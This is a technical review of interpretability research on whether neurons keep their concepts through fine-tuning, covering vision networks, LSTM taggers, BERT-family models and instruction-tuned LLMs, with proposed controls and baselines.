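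In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on Places365, which has 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They also fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on Places on ImageNet. At intervals during fine-tuning, they labelled the 256 units in the last convolutional layer by how well each unit's activations overlapped with the marked regions in Broden, the probe dataset. They used the same probe images each time, so different images can't explain a change in a unit's label.

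When a network trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on Places, 139 units (54%) had the same label before and after. In the other direction, 135 units (53%) did. With 256 units and one run each way, a difference of four units doesn't show that either direction preserves more labels.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the old and new concepts of the 117 units whose labels changed on the way from ImageNet to Places:

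| What the old and new concepts share | Units | Share of changed units |
|---|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 | 40% |
| Similar texture | 31 | 26% |
| Similar colour | 18 | 15% |
| Similar kind of object | 13 | 11% |
| No clear similarity | 8 | 7% |

Unit 15 changed from white dogs to waterfalls, passing through "white" and "crystalline". White fur and falling water are both pale and finely textured, so training may have adapted an existing detector instead of building a new one. In the Places network, unit 132 changed from "hair" to "dog" early in fine-tuning on ImageNet, which has many classes of dog.

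Another possible explanation for unit 15's sequence of labels is that the unit responded to waterfalls from the start, but at lower activations than to dogs, just as neuron 136 in ResNet-50 responded to dogs at lower activations than to snow. Fine-tuning would then have needed only to weaken the response to dogs. Overlap scores for both "dog" and "waterfall" at each stage would help settle this, because a new response to waterfalls should raise the waterfall score, while a weakened response to dogs should lower the dog score.

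The fine-tuned networks reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch on the new task, and did so faster. Zhou and colleagues attribute the speed to feature reuse.

### How many labels would match anyway

The figure of 139 units has no baseline, since the experiment didn't measure how many labels would match by chance or how many would change if the network stayed the same. The effect of chance is easy to estimate. If a share $p_c$ of units has label *c* before fine-tuning and a share $q_c$ has it afterwards, then random pairing gives an expected agreement of

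$$P_{\text{chance}}=\sum_c p_c\,q_c$$

With 40 equally common labels, 2.5% of units would match by chance, or about 6 of the 256. If one label covered a fifth of the units in both networks and the other 39 shared the rest equally, 5.6% would match by chance, or about 14 units. Chance therefore can't explain 139 matches.

Unstable labels are a more serious problem, because they make units appear to change when they haven't. Suppose that fine-tuning changed nothing, and that the procedure gave each unit its usual label 74% of the time, independently in the two networks. Then about 55% of units (0.74²) would get their usual label both times, which is close to the observed result. Independence is an extreme assumption, because the procedure would often make the same mistake twice when both networks saw the same images.

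Some of the labels seem to have been fragile. In the human evaluation of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 75% of the automatic object labels but only 39% of the texture labels. A poor label can still be stable, so these figures don't measure instability directly. Labels also depend on the activation threshold. At the usual threshold, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a looser threshold "brown" was the best label for both. The count of 139 also covers all 256 units in the layer, but only 194 of them had a description that raters considered valid. For the others, several labels may have had similarly low scores, so a small shift could have changed which one scored highest.

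Further training may also change units' labels even when the task stays the same. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on Places from scratch, two of its units responded to roads before becoming detectors of cars and airplanes. Those units were still developing, so they are a poor comparison for units in a finished network. A better control would be to keep training the finished ImageNet network on ImageNet.

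The similarities between old and new concepts also need a control, because a pair could count as similar in any of four ways and many unrelated concepts share a colour or a rough shape. Someone could shuffle the 117 new concepts among the units, then sort the real and shuffled pairs without knowing which were which. If 80 of the shuffled pairs also seemed similar, the 109 similar pairs in the table would be much weaker evidence of reuse.

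The count of 117 probably overstates how many units changed concept, since unstable labels remove some matches and chance adds few. The true number could still be higher, because a broad label such as "dog" can stay the same while the unit's response shifts from one breed to another.

### From news to tweets

Meftah and colleagues studied a network that assigns a grammatical label to each word in a sentence. The network represents each word as numbers, using both the whole word and its letters. A layer of 200 LSTM units combines this with information from the rest of the sentence, and an output layer selects the label. They trained the network on about 912,000 words from the *Wall Street Journal* and then fine-tuned it on collections of tweets, one of which, TweeBank, had only about 25,000 words for training. Unlike in the image experiments, the task stayed nearly the same and mainly the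 text changed, but the sets of labels differed, so the output layer had to start again from random weights.

After fine-tuning, most units correlated highly with the same units before fine-tuning in all three tasks studied: labelling parts of speech, grouping words into phrases (chunking), and finding names of people, places and organisations. The results appear as a heat map without numbers, so the exact correlations are not available.

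A high correlation between a unit's activations before and after fine-tuning can hide a change that affects only a few words. Suppose a unit responds exactly as before to 95% of the words in tweets, but its activations on the other 5%, all slang, are now unrelated to the old ones. If the activations have the same average and spread in both groups, the correlation is still 0.95, even though the slang may be just what the network needed to learn.

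Meftah and colleagues also plotted each unit's top ten words every few epochs, at both the positive and negative ends of its range. Before fine-tuning, the top words for unit 169 were proper nouns such as "George" and "Washington". During fine-tuning on TweeBank, they included "Man" and "Father", which were capitalized but weren't proper nouns.

Unit 169 may have responded to capitals all along, although its concept appears to have widened from proper nouns to capitalised words. In edited news, a capital letter inside a sentence nearly always marks a proper noun, so a unit that detects capitals and a unit that detects names would have almost the same top words. Meftah and colleagues take a similar view, describing the pre-trained units as failing to discard a pattern from news. If the unit always detected capitals, it didn't change, and "proper noun" was the wrong name for it from the beginning.

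Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by running "father" and "Father" through the news model in the same sentence. The network converts words to lower case before looking up their word vectors, so only the part that processes letters can detect a capital. If the unit's activation rose sharply for "Father", the unit was already responding to capitals before the model was fine-tuned on tweets.

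Other units kept a rule that was less useful for tweets. Unit 196 responded to contractions with an apostrophe, but one of the tweet datasets puts "i'm" and "it's" in a different class from "can't" and "don't". Unit 64, which responded to plural proper nouns, also responded in tweets to possessives missing an apostrophe, such as "Timbers" for "Timber's". Meftah and colleagues chose these units because they were interesting, and report that they couldn't interpret many others. The lists are therefore evidence that units can keep an old response, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

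### Corrected and spoiled predictions

To find out whether these old responses did any harm, Meftah and colleagues compared the fine-tuned network with one that they had trained on tweets from scratch. They counted the words that only the fine-tuned network labelled correctly and the words that only the network trained from scratch labelled correctly. With *N* words in total, the gain from pre-training is

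$$\text{gain}=\frac{N_{\text{corrected}}}{N}-\frac{N_{\text{spoiled}}}{N}$$

On the chunking validation set of 2,242 words, fine-tuning corrected about 4.7% of the predictions (roughly 105) and turned about 1.7% (roughly 38) from right to wrong, for a net gain of about 3 percentage points.

Some of the spoiled predictions across the datasets seem to come from patterns learned from news text. The fine-tuned networks labelled "Award" and "Night" as proper nouns and "Father" as part of a person's name. They treated the "'s" in tweets as a possessive ending when it was short for "is". They also made mistakes on "luv", "nvr" and "wont", which rarely appear in newspapers.

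However, some of the 38 errors may not come from pre-training. Two networks with different random starting weights also get different words wrong, even if both learn only from tweets. In the same study, averaging the predictions of two such networks raised chunking accuracy on the test set from 85.96% to 86.72%, which suggests that their mistakes were partly different. The comparison lacks a baseline, which is the share of words that one network trained from scratch gets right and another gets wrong. If that were also about 1.7%, the spoiled predictions wouldn't be evidence against pre-training.

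Meftah and colleagues infer that the pre-trained units are biased towards news, which makes it hard for them to learn patterns specific to tweets. They acknowledge assuming that a high correlation means a high bias. The correlations and word lists support only the claim that many units respond much as they did before fine-tuning, and they don't link particular units to particular errors. In the TweeBank network, unit 169 responds to capitalised words and the network mislabels "Night" as a proper noun, but no one switched the unit off to see whether the error went away.

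### What the random units added

If pre-trained units do not easily learn new patterns, adding randomly initialised units should help. Meftah and colleagues added 200 such units with their own output layer, then added this branch's predictions to those of the pre-trained branch.

At first this had little effect, because the pre-trained units dominated and the random branch's weights stayed close to zero. The researchers then scaled the outputs of both branches to the same length, trained the random branch alone for a while before training both together, and had the network learn how heavily to weight each branch for each label. They called the complete method PretRand. The table gives test accuracy in percent for three part-of-speech datasets (TPoS, ArK and TweeBank) and one chunking dataset (TChunk).

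| Network | TPoS | ArK | TweeBank | TChunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 200 units | 86.82 | 91.10 | 91.66 | 85.96 |
| From scratch, 400 units | 86.61 | 91.31 | 91.81 | 87.11 |
| Fine-tuned, 200 units | 89.57 | 92.09 | 93.23 | 88.86 |
| Average of a fine-tuned network and one from scratch | 88.74 | 91.67 | 93.06 | 88.78 |
| Fine-tuned with random units, none of the three changes | 90.54 | 92.19 | 93.28 | 88.66 |
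| PretRand | 91.27 | 93.81 | 95.11 | 89.95 |

PretRand was better than ordinary fine-tuning on all four datasets, by between 1.1 and 1.9 points. It spoiled about 0.94 percentage points fewer predictions on average and corrected about 0.45 points more. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, since doubling the number of units in a network trained from scratch had little effect on three of the datasets. PretRand also did better than averaging two separate networks.

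But random units without the three changes helped noticeably only on TPoS, and they slightly lowered the score on TChunk. When Meftah and colleagues removed the changes one after another, the largest drop on ArK, from 93.56% to 92.19%, came when they removed the scaling. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how the network combines its branches. A fairer test of the bias explanation would give the network two pre-trained branches, with the same scaling and extra training. If that network did as well as PretRand, the benefit wouldn't depend on the new units being random.

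### Reuse or failure to learn

A unit may keep its old response after fine-tuning because the response is useful for the new task. For example, a network that already detects names doesn't need to learn them again when it is fine-tuned on tweets. The unit may also keep its response because training failed to change it, even though a different response would have been better. Or the new output layer may give the unit almost no weight, so training has little effect on it. A high correlation or an unchanged label is consistent with all three explanations.

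Researchers could separate these cases by ablating units and measuring the effect on different kinds of word. For example, if switching off unit 169 in the fine-tuned network makes the network worse at recognising "George" as a name, the network is reusing the old response. If it makes the network better at recognising that "Night" isn't a name, the old response is causing errors. If both happen, researchers could count the words affected each way to see whether the unit helps overall. If neither happens, the network may not use the unit, or other units may compensate for its loss.

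To learn how a unit's starting weights affect what it learns, researchers could give the most persistent units random weights before fine-tuning, then repeat the training with several seeds. Ablation after fine-tuning can't show this. As a control, they could do the same to an equal number of units that normally change. If detectors for words such as "wanna" and "gonna" appeared only when the persistent units were randomized, that would suggest that those units' old responses had been blocking new ones. Meftah and colleagues similarly propose, as future work, removing the most biased units before fine-tuning.

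A missing detector also doesn't prove that the network failed to learn, because the information may be spread over several units. Researchers could check this by comparing the scores of a probe for "wanna" and similar words on the fine-tuned network and on the one trained from scratch.

The existing results suggest that reuse is the main effect. The fine-tuned image networks were almost as accurate as those trained from scratch, and the fine-tuned word-labelling networks did better than those trained from scratch on every tweet dataset. A failure to learn could still affect particular words. There is some evidence for this, because PretRand's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning grew with the amount of tweet data. If the old units had only lacked examples, more data should have let them catch up. Meftah and colleagues instead suggest that the advantage grew because the random units need plenty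 of data before they can compete.

### Base and instruction-tuned language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 has measured what persists through fine-tuning in transformers with hundreds of thousands of neurons. The studies described here compare weights, the effects of ablation, or sets of neurons selected for some purpose. None of them repeats the two founding experiments by comparing the top-activating inputs of the same neurons before and after instruction tuning.

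The highest figures for how many neurons keep their concepts come from decoding weights. *Flash Interpretability* decoded the weights that read from the model's internal vector, which suggest what a neuron responds to. In Llama 3.1 8B, 75.4% of 458,752 neurons kept the same top token after instruction tuning, and about 113,000 changed. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so random agreement would be very rare unless many neurons shared a few top tokens.

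There is more evidence for neuron 1,442 in layer 26, which had "dog" as its favourite token in both versions. In the base model, changing its activation moved the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" from zero to over 0.9. With the neuron fixed at a high value, all the instruction-tuned model's published answers to a question about its favourite animal were about dogs. The neuron therefore kept both its label and its effect on the output after instruction tuning, but a neuron picked for being a clear example may be unusually stable.

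*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked at entropy neurons, which researchers associate with how confident a model is in its next token. These neurons have large outgoing weights but do little to favour one token over another. The study picked the ten clearest examples in the last MLP layer of each model. It then compared five pairs of base and further-trained models from Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and found that each pair shared eight to ten of these neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, that layer has 14,336 neurons, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.007 neurons on average. The result is strong, but it covers only a few extreme neurons in one layer, selected by their weights.

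Ablation and prediction studies also find continuity. Besides the three neurons in Qwen2.5, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* found seven in Llama 3.3 70B whose removal raised perplexity into the millions. Removing the same seven had a similar effect in related models, including base versions. *CRANE* found that switching off the base model's language neurons in the chat model did the clearest damage for Vietnamese. Switching off neurons that other methods had selected by activation alone had only small and inconsistent effects, so the evidence of persistence depends on how researchers choose the neurons.

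*H-Neurons* worked in the opposite direction, applying hallucination classifiers from six instruction-tuned models to their base models. The classifiers did better than guessing for every model on all three sets of questions, and scored above 86% for the Mistral models on one set. But each classifier combines many neurons, so it could still work even if some of them had changed.

The same study ranked all neurons by how much instruction tuning had changed their weights, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least, so an average neuron would be at 0.5. The hallucination neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small, but in the Gemma and Llama models the reported averages were only "above 0.58", which could mean a small difference from other neurons. The ranks also don't measure how large the changes were, because some neurons would rank as the least changed even if all of them had changed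 a lot.

Studies that compare sets of highly ranked neurons find less stability. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests. These neurons lay mainly in the late layers of both base and instruction-tuned models, but switching them off sharply reduced refusals only in the instruction-tuned ones. In *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, the neurons most often active on a given instruction had a similar distribution across layers before and after fine-tuning, but the number of specialised neurons grew. A similar distribution doesn't mean the neurons are the same, and *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), which compares general and medical models, makes the same point about similar rates of activity.

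### Why the measurements are hard to compare

Requiring a neuron to stay in a small top group is a much stricter test of persistence than requiring its response to stay similar. Suppose researchers score each neuron's importance to a task in both the base and the fine-tuned model, the scores follow a normal distribution, and their correlation between the two models is 0.9. If the researchers select the top 0.1% of neurons in each model, the two sets will share only about 44% of their neurons. With a correlation of 0.8, they will share about 26%. Most selected neurons score just above the cut-off, so a small shift can move them below it.

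Real scores need not follow a normal distribution, so these percentages are only a guide, but they show that an overlap of about a quarter is compatible with substantial continuity across the whole population of neurons. That overlap is far above chance, since two random sets of that size would share only 0.1% of their neurons on average. Using only a handful of prompts to select neurons would lower the overlap further. Researchers could measure this effect by selecting neurons twice in the base model, with different prompts for the same task. If those two sets also shared only a quarter of their neurons, the same overlap with the fine-tuned model would not be evidence of change.

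How much neurons seem to change after fine-tuning can also depend on the text used to compare them. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The two versions had similar activations throughout the network when they processed ordinary web text, but the activations in their later layers differed when they processed instructions.

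How much changes may also depend on what the fine-tuning is for. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compared directions in activation space, which are combinations of many units. A direction that separates true statements from false ones in the base model worked nearly as well in the instruction-tuned model. On one set of statements about cities, classifiers from the two versions of Mistral both reached about 96% accuracy. But directions related to refusing requests, a behaviour that instruction tuning deliberately trains, transferred poorly. Some of a layer's components can change even if its activations stay similar overall. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that activation vectors before and after fine-tuning were closely aligned, but learned features were disrupted.

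Some units would change concepts even without instruction tuning. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* examined whether neurons with close counterparts in separately trained models kept those counterparts later in pre-training. More neurons kept them between late checkpoints than between early ones, and neurons in the middle layers were the least likely to keep them. A comparison of base and instruction-tuned models should therefore report each layer separately.

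Researchers could test directly whether neurons' top-activating inputs show the same concepts after fine-tuning. They could take a random sample of neurons from every layer, run the same web text and instructions through a model before and after fine-tuning, and count how many neurons keep their concept on each kind of text. They could then compare those counts with the results for two late checkpoints of the base model.

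## Whether fine-tuning concentrates or spreads concepts

Fine-tuning can change how many units carry a concept even when the network still detects it. For example, ten units might respond to praise in the base model but only two in the fine-tuned model. Researchers call such changes specialisation, localisation or sparsification, and often use one word for several different quantities. Breadth is how many different kinds of input one unit responds to. Spread is how many units carry information about one concept. Concentration of activity is the share of a layer's total activation that comes from its most active units.

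### Measuring breadth, spread and concentration

Researchers can calculate both breadth and spread from a single table, with a row for each unit, a column for each concept, and a number in each cell for how closely the two are associated. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, call this number saliency. It is the normalised mutual information between unit *i*'s activations $\mathbf{a}_i$ and labels $\mathbf{b}_j$ that mark which inputs contain concept *j*:

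$$\text{saliency}(i,j)=\hat I(\mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{b}_j)$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present. Saliency ranges from 0, where the activation provides no information about the concept, to 1. It does not distinguish positive from negative associations, so a unit that is inactive whenever a dog appears can score as high as one that is active only for dogs.

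For breadth, Knauer and colleagues divide each saliency by the total for its row, which gives the unit's selectivity for the concept:

$$\text{selectivity}(i,j)=\frac{\text{saliency}(i,j)}{\sum_{c}\text{saliency}(i,c)}$$

If a unit has a saliency of 0.6 for dogs and 0.2 for horses, and these are the only concepts in the table, its selectivity for dogs is 0.75. Adding a column for violins, with a saliency of 0.4, lowers the selectivity for dogs to 0.5, although the unit hasn't changed. A comparison before and after fine-tuning therefore needs the same list of concepts for both models.

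Knauer and colleagues applied these measures to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using records from a hospital emergency department. The concepts were diagnostic codes at three levels of detail, such as "signs and symptoms", "shock" and "cardiogenic shock". To see what chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffled the labels among patients and recalculated both scores. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective for any code. Selectivity was higher for the 24 broadest codes than for the hundreds of narrower ones, because the shorter list gives a smaller total to divide by. They studied only one version of the network, so their results don't show what fine-tuning does.

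For spread, the division goes down the columns instead. Let $p_i$ be unit *i*'s share of a concept's total saliency. The effective number of units is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Suppose a concept has a saliency of 0.3 in each of three units. Each unit's share is one third, and the effective number of units is 3. If the saliencies change to 0.8, 0.05 and 0.05, the shares become about 0.89, 0.06 and 0.06, and the effective number falls to about 1.3. The concept has become concentrated in one unit, although its total saliency is still 0.9.

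The effective number doesn't depend on the total, so it would also be 3 if all three saliencies dropped to 0.03 and the concept had nearly vanished. Researchers should report both the effective number and the total. They should also correct for chance, because estimates of mutual information tend to be slightly above zero even for unrelated units. If one unit has a saliency of 0.8 and 1,000 others have 0.001 each by chance, the effective number is about 5 instead of 1. Subtracting the average saliency measured on the shuffled data would remove most of this error.

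Spread can fall while breadth stays the same. Suppose two units each have a saliency of 0.4 for both dogs and violins. After fine-tuning, one unit has a saliency of 0.8 for both concepts and the other has zero for both. Each concept's effective number of units has fallen from 2 to 1, but the unit that still responds has the same selectivity for dogs as before, 0.5.

Concentration of activity doesn't require any concepts. If $A_u$ is the sum of unit *u*'s activations over a dataset, the share of the *m* most active units is

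$$\text{share}_m=\frac{\sum_{u\in\text{top }m}A_u}{\sum_u A_u}$$

Suppose two units have the same total activation, and fine-tuning multiplies all of one unit's activations by ten. That unit's share of their combined activation rises from 50% to 91%. Every saliency stays the same, because rescaling a unit's activations doesn't change the information they carry about the input.

### TX-Ray's LSTM

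In 2020, Rethmeier and colleagues published an experiment that bears on all three quantities. They pre-trained their 1,500-unit LSTM for 50 epochs on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then attached a small classifier that read the hidden state at the end of a film review and labelled the review positive or negative. During fine-tuning they kept the word vectors fixed and stopped training the network to predict the next word, so that any change in the units came from the labels. They aimed for an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only about 80%, to see the effect of moderate fine-tuning.

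Because TX-Ray credits each token only to its most active unit, some units are credited with no tokens. When the base model processed Wikipedia text and film reviews, 1,323 units were credited with tokens from both. When the base and fine-tuned models processed the same reviews, only 675 units were credited with tokens in both models. Another 85 were credited with tokens only after fine-tuning. Rethmeier and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had made the network stop using nearly half its units.

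On reviews, the number of units with a list fell by at least 563, from at least 1,323 before fine-tuning to 760 (675 + 85) afterwards. Rethmeier and colleagues call the 740 units without a list after fine-tuning "avoided", but up to 92 of them already had empty lists before it. The drop from 1,323 to 675 isn't a before-and-after comparison, because the first number comes from one model on two kinds of text and the second from two models on one kind of text.

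Pre-training had the opposite effect. Only 544 units had a list after both epoch 1 and epoch 48, while 1,335 had one after both epoch 48 and epoch 49, so at most 709 units had a list after epoch 1. The number of units with lists at least roughly doubled during pre-training, then fell sharply during fine-tuning.

Some of the 85 gained units had long word lists that seem to fit the new task. The most active unit had 141 words, including "great", "superb" and "famous", but also "french" and "english". Other units had a single word. Rethmeier and colleagues suggest that a unit with only "walter" detects reviews of the television series *Breaking Bad*, and that one with only "archer" may detect the animated series *Archer*. The evidence for the second is especially thin, because the unit's recorded activations add up to 0.48, which a single occurrence of the word could produce.

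Among the 675 units with lists before and after fine-tuning, the lists of tokens grew by 4.6% on average, while the lists of parts of speech (classes such as noun, verb and adjective) shrank by 32.8%. So these units became slightly broader in vocabulary and narrower in grammar. For example, a unit might gain several adjectives while losing its few nouns and verbs. In a similar example from *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one concept if the categories are classes of animal such as mammals, but two if they are species. The grammatical figure is less certain because the part-of-speech labels came from an automatic tagger that worked noticeably badly on the reviews.

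Activity was highly concentrated after fine-tuning, with the 20 most active units producing 83% of the recorded activation. Rethmeier and colleagues plotted the units' activations in order of size and found a much steeper curve after fine-tuning than before. This supports an increase in concentration, but they give no matching percentage for the base model, and the graph doesn't show how large the increase was.

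They then removed four groups of units from the fine-tuned network and measured the effect on its F1 score. The changes are relative, so a drop from 80 to 77 is −3.75%.

| Units removed | Share of recorded activation | Change in training F1 | Change in test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 740 with empty lists | 0% | +3.65% | +2.80% |
| 20 least active with a list | 0.004% | −3.79% | 0.00% |
| 20 most active | 83.12% | −4.99% | −1.43% |
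| 85 that gained a list | 3.006% | −3.71% | −3.87% |

Rethmeier and colleagues read these results as support for their method. They think the 740 units contributed noise, and that the 20 least active had overfitted, because removing those 20 hurt performance only on the training reviews. In their view, the network could still perform well enough without its 20 most active units because other units had partly duplicated what those had learned in pre-training, whereas the 85 gained units had no such duplicates.

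### Empty lists and silent units

A unit with an empty list may still be active. Suppose units A, B and C each output 0.4 on a different third of the words and 0.3 on the rest. Each is the most active unit for a third of the words, so each has a list. If fine-tuning doubles C's activations, C outputs 0.8 or 0.6 and is the most active unit for every word. A and B now have empty lists, although they respond as before. C's share of the recorded activation rises from 33% to 100%, but its share of all activation rises only to 50%.

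The earliest version of the paper, from 2019, called units with empty lists "dead", which the published version changed to "avoided" or "un-preferred". Rethmeier and colleagues also acknowledged in the 2019 version that using one maximum per token is "a strong assumption" for networks like LSTMs, in which many units are active at once, and they planned to record several.

The paper's own pruning results show that the 740 units weren't silent. Removing a unit that always outputs zero can't affect the score, but removing these raised it by about 3%. Removing the 20 least active units lowered the training score by almost 4%, even though each had a single word on its list and together they produced only 0.004% of the recorded activation. These units probably affected the classifier through activations that TX-Ray didn't record because another unit's activation was higher.

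The longer token lists may also be a product of the method. It divided the same 400,000 tokens among at least 1,323 units before fine-tuning and only 760 after, so the average rose from at most 302 tokens per listed unit to 526. That increase alone would probably lengthen the lists, even if no unit responded to anything new.

The paper also reports that token lists became 42.5% shorter after fine-tuning across all 1,500 units, including those with empty lists. If this is the change in average length, the average word appeared on 42.5% fewer lists, since the reviews were the same both times. This means that fewer different units were the most active unit for some occurrence of the word. The lists don't show how many other units carried information about it.

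For the pruning tests, Rethmeier and colleagues also report no repeated runs and no results for removing randomly chosen units. Removing 20 barely active units, the 20 most active units or the 85 gained units lowered the training score by similar amounts, between 3.7% and 5.0%, so removing a random group might have done the same. The 85 gained units may have mattered more on the test set because there were more of them. Removing them lowered the test score by about 0.05% per unit, compared with 0.07% for the 20 most active. The experiment also covered only one network and one task.

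The best-supported finding is that the most active unit for a given word came from a much smaller group of units after fine-tuning. It is unclear whether information about words or sentiment was also confined to fewer units. Researchers could find out by calculating every unit's saliency for the same concepts before and after fine-tuning.

### Where the grammatical information went

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, studied spread more directly. They used three transformers: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and XLNet, which learns to predict words in varying orders. Each has 9,984 units, with 768 in each of 13 layers. They fine-tuned each model on six tasks, three times per task, and tested how well a simple classifier could identify each word's part of speech from the activations.

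The classifier gives each unit a weight for each part of speech, and Durrani and colleagues ranked the units by these weights. During training, the classifier minimised its prediction error plus two penalties:

$$\lambda_1\|\theta\|_1+\lambda_2\|\theta\|_2^2$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights. The first penalty favours putting weight on a few units, and the second favours spreading it among units that carry similar information. Durrani and colleagues then trained new classifiers on only the top 5% of units (about 500) or the bottom 5%. To check that a classifier wasn't just memorising words, they compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on a control task.

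In all three base models, the top 5% of units alone matched the accuracy of the whole network. The bottom 5% did almost as well, reaching 95.3% in RoBERTa compared with 96.7% for the top 5%, so grammatical information wasn't confined to the top units. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, reports that researchers could extract a small sufficient set of neurons for any concept they studied, but that some concepts were spread over many neurons and others over few. The size of the smallest sufficient set therefore doesn't measure how widely a concept is spread.

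After fine-tuning, the top units still reached between 94.7% and 96.0% in every model. The bottom units differed much more:

| Fine-tuning task | BERT, bottom 5% | RoBERTa, bottom 5% | XLNet, bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 94.9% | 95.3% | 91.2% |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 94.6% | 91.9% | 78.8% |
| Matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 94.6% | 84.3% | 10.3% |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 93.9% | 84.8% | 41.1% |
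| Inference, smaller dataset (RTE) | 94.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST) | 94.2% | 60.4% | 35.2% |
| Rating similarity (STS) | 94.6% | 85.9% | 88.1% |

Durrani and colleagues conclude that after fine-tuning, information about parts of speech, phrase boundaries and categories of meaning became less distributed in RoBERTa and XLNet but remained widespread in BERT. The size of the effect depended on the task. In XLNet, the bottom units scored 88.1% after training on similarity ratings but only 10.3% after training on questions and answers.

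The score for the bottom 5% of units can't show how much the spread fell. If only those 500 units lost their information and the other 9,484 kept theirs, the score would collapse, but the effective number would fall by only about 5%. Tests of whole layers suggest a larger loss. Accuracy dropped by more than 35% in RoBERTa's upper layers and more than 70% in XLNet's, with the decline starting around layer 5. BERT kept its grammatical information up to layer 9 for most tasks.

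The top-ranked units also moved towards the lower layers in RoBERTa and XLNet, which Durrani and colleagues describe as information relocating. But the ranking is relative, so if units in the upper layers lose information, units in the lower layers move up even if they haven't changed. The lower layers' accuracy never rose above the base model's best, and in RoBERTa and XLNet it stayed slightly below. The results therefore fit a loss from the upper layers at least as well as a transfer to the lower ones.

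Removing whole layers gave results in line with this. On a task of matching questions to answers, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 90.0% without its top six layers, but to 63.7% without its bottom six. BERT's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 87.6% without its top six layers and to 83.7% without its bottom six. Durrani and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's larger drop to the loss of its grammatical information. However, the lower layers supply all the input to the later layers, so the test can't isolate the effect of losing grammatical information.

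One of the tasks, like the one in TX-Ray's experiment, involved judging the sentiment of film reviews. In that experiment, individual LSTM units appeared on the lists for fewer parts of speech. This change in breadth neither implies nor follows from the change in spread in RoBERTa and XLNet, where fewer units carried information about parts of speech.

### Breadth and spread in recent transformers

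Newer results suggest that spread can rise for one concept while falling for another. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to read information about the fine-tuning task from each layer. Probe performance rose after fine-tuning for every model and task. Attention changed unevenly across layers, the changes differed by model and task, and smaller models changed more than larger ones.

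Durrani and colleagues tested grammar, which the models were not being trained on, whereas the 2026 study tested information about the fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen concepts relevant to the task in many layers while the upper layers lose other concepts. But a probe that reads a whole layer can't show how many of its units carry the information. The effective number of units carrying it could fall within every layer even as the probe's accuracy rises.

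*Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* counted the neurons specific to each of 1,200 instructions, which were of six kinds, including summarising, coding and solving maths problems. The neurons specific to an instruction were those with activations above zero on the largest shares of its tokens. After fine-tuning, Llama 2, Mistral and a Qwen model had more of these neurons. In the two Llama examples examined in detail, the increase was mainly in the early and late layers. The average Jaccard index between the sets before and after fine-tuning ranged from 0.38 to 0.62, depending on the model and the kind of instruction. Two sets of equal size with these values would share between 55% and 77% of their neurons.

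The growing number of neurons could come from a general rise in how often neurons are active, which would put more of them above a fixed cut-off, rather than from an increase in spread. The study measured how often neurons are active, not what they represent, so a neuron that is active on every token of every text would count as specific to every instruction. The sets do contain some information about the kind of task, because instructions of the same kind shared more neurons than instructions of different kinds.

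The Qwen model in this study is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many small networks, or experts. Fine-tuning hardly changed how often the model used each expert, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 between the frequencies before and after. The sets of neurons specific to an instruction before and after fine-tuning overlapped much less. Activity can therefore shift among the units inside large components while its distribution across those components stays nearly the same.

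There is less evidence about breadth. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared models that write from left to right with versions further trained to fill in masked words. In the original models, early-layer neurons fell into sharply defined categories that depended on the task. In a task that involved working out who a sentence refers to, 2,821 of Llama's early-layer neurons responded strongly to descriptive adjectives and similar words. In another task, over 1,000 responded to numerical or technical content. After the further training, the largest categories typically had 50 to 200 neurons, which responded to broad cues about the text's genre.

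This change is towards greater breadth, but it comes from an unusual kind of fine-tuning that changes how the model generates text. The comparison sorts neurons by their strongest response, so a neuron that moved from "adjectives" to a genre category could still carry information about adjectives. The smaller categories therefore don't show that concepts became less spread out.

Counting concepts is also difficult when one word has several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that measures of polysemanticity in GPT-2 mostly flagged neurons that detect the form of a word. Of these form detectors, 67.3% did not distinguish between the word's senses, and only 0.1% were selective for one sense. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may seem to represent two unrelated concepts when it represents only the word itself. TX-Ray's lists avoid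 this error because they count each word once, but for the same reason they would not show that a unit had narrowed from both senses to one.

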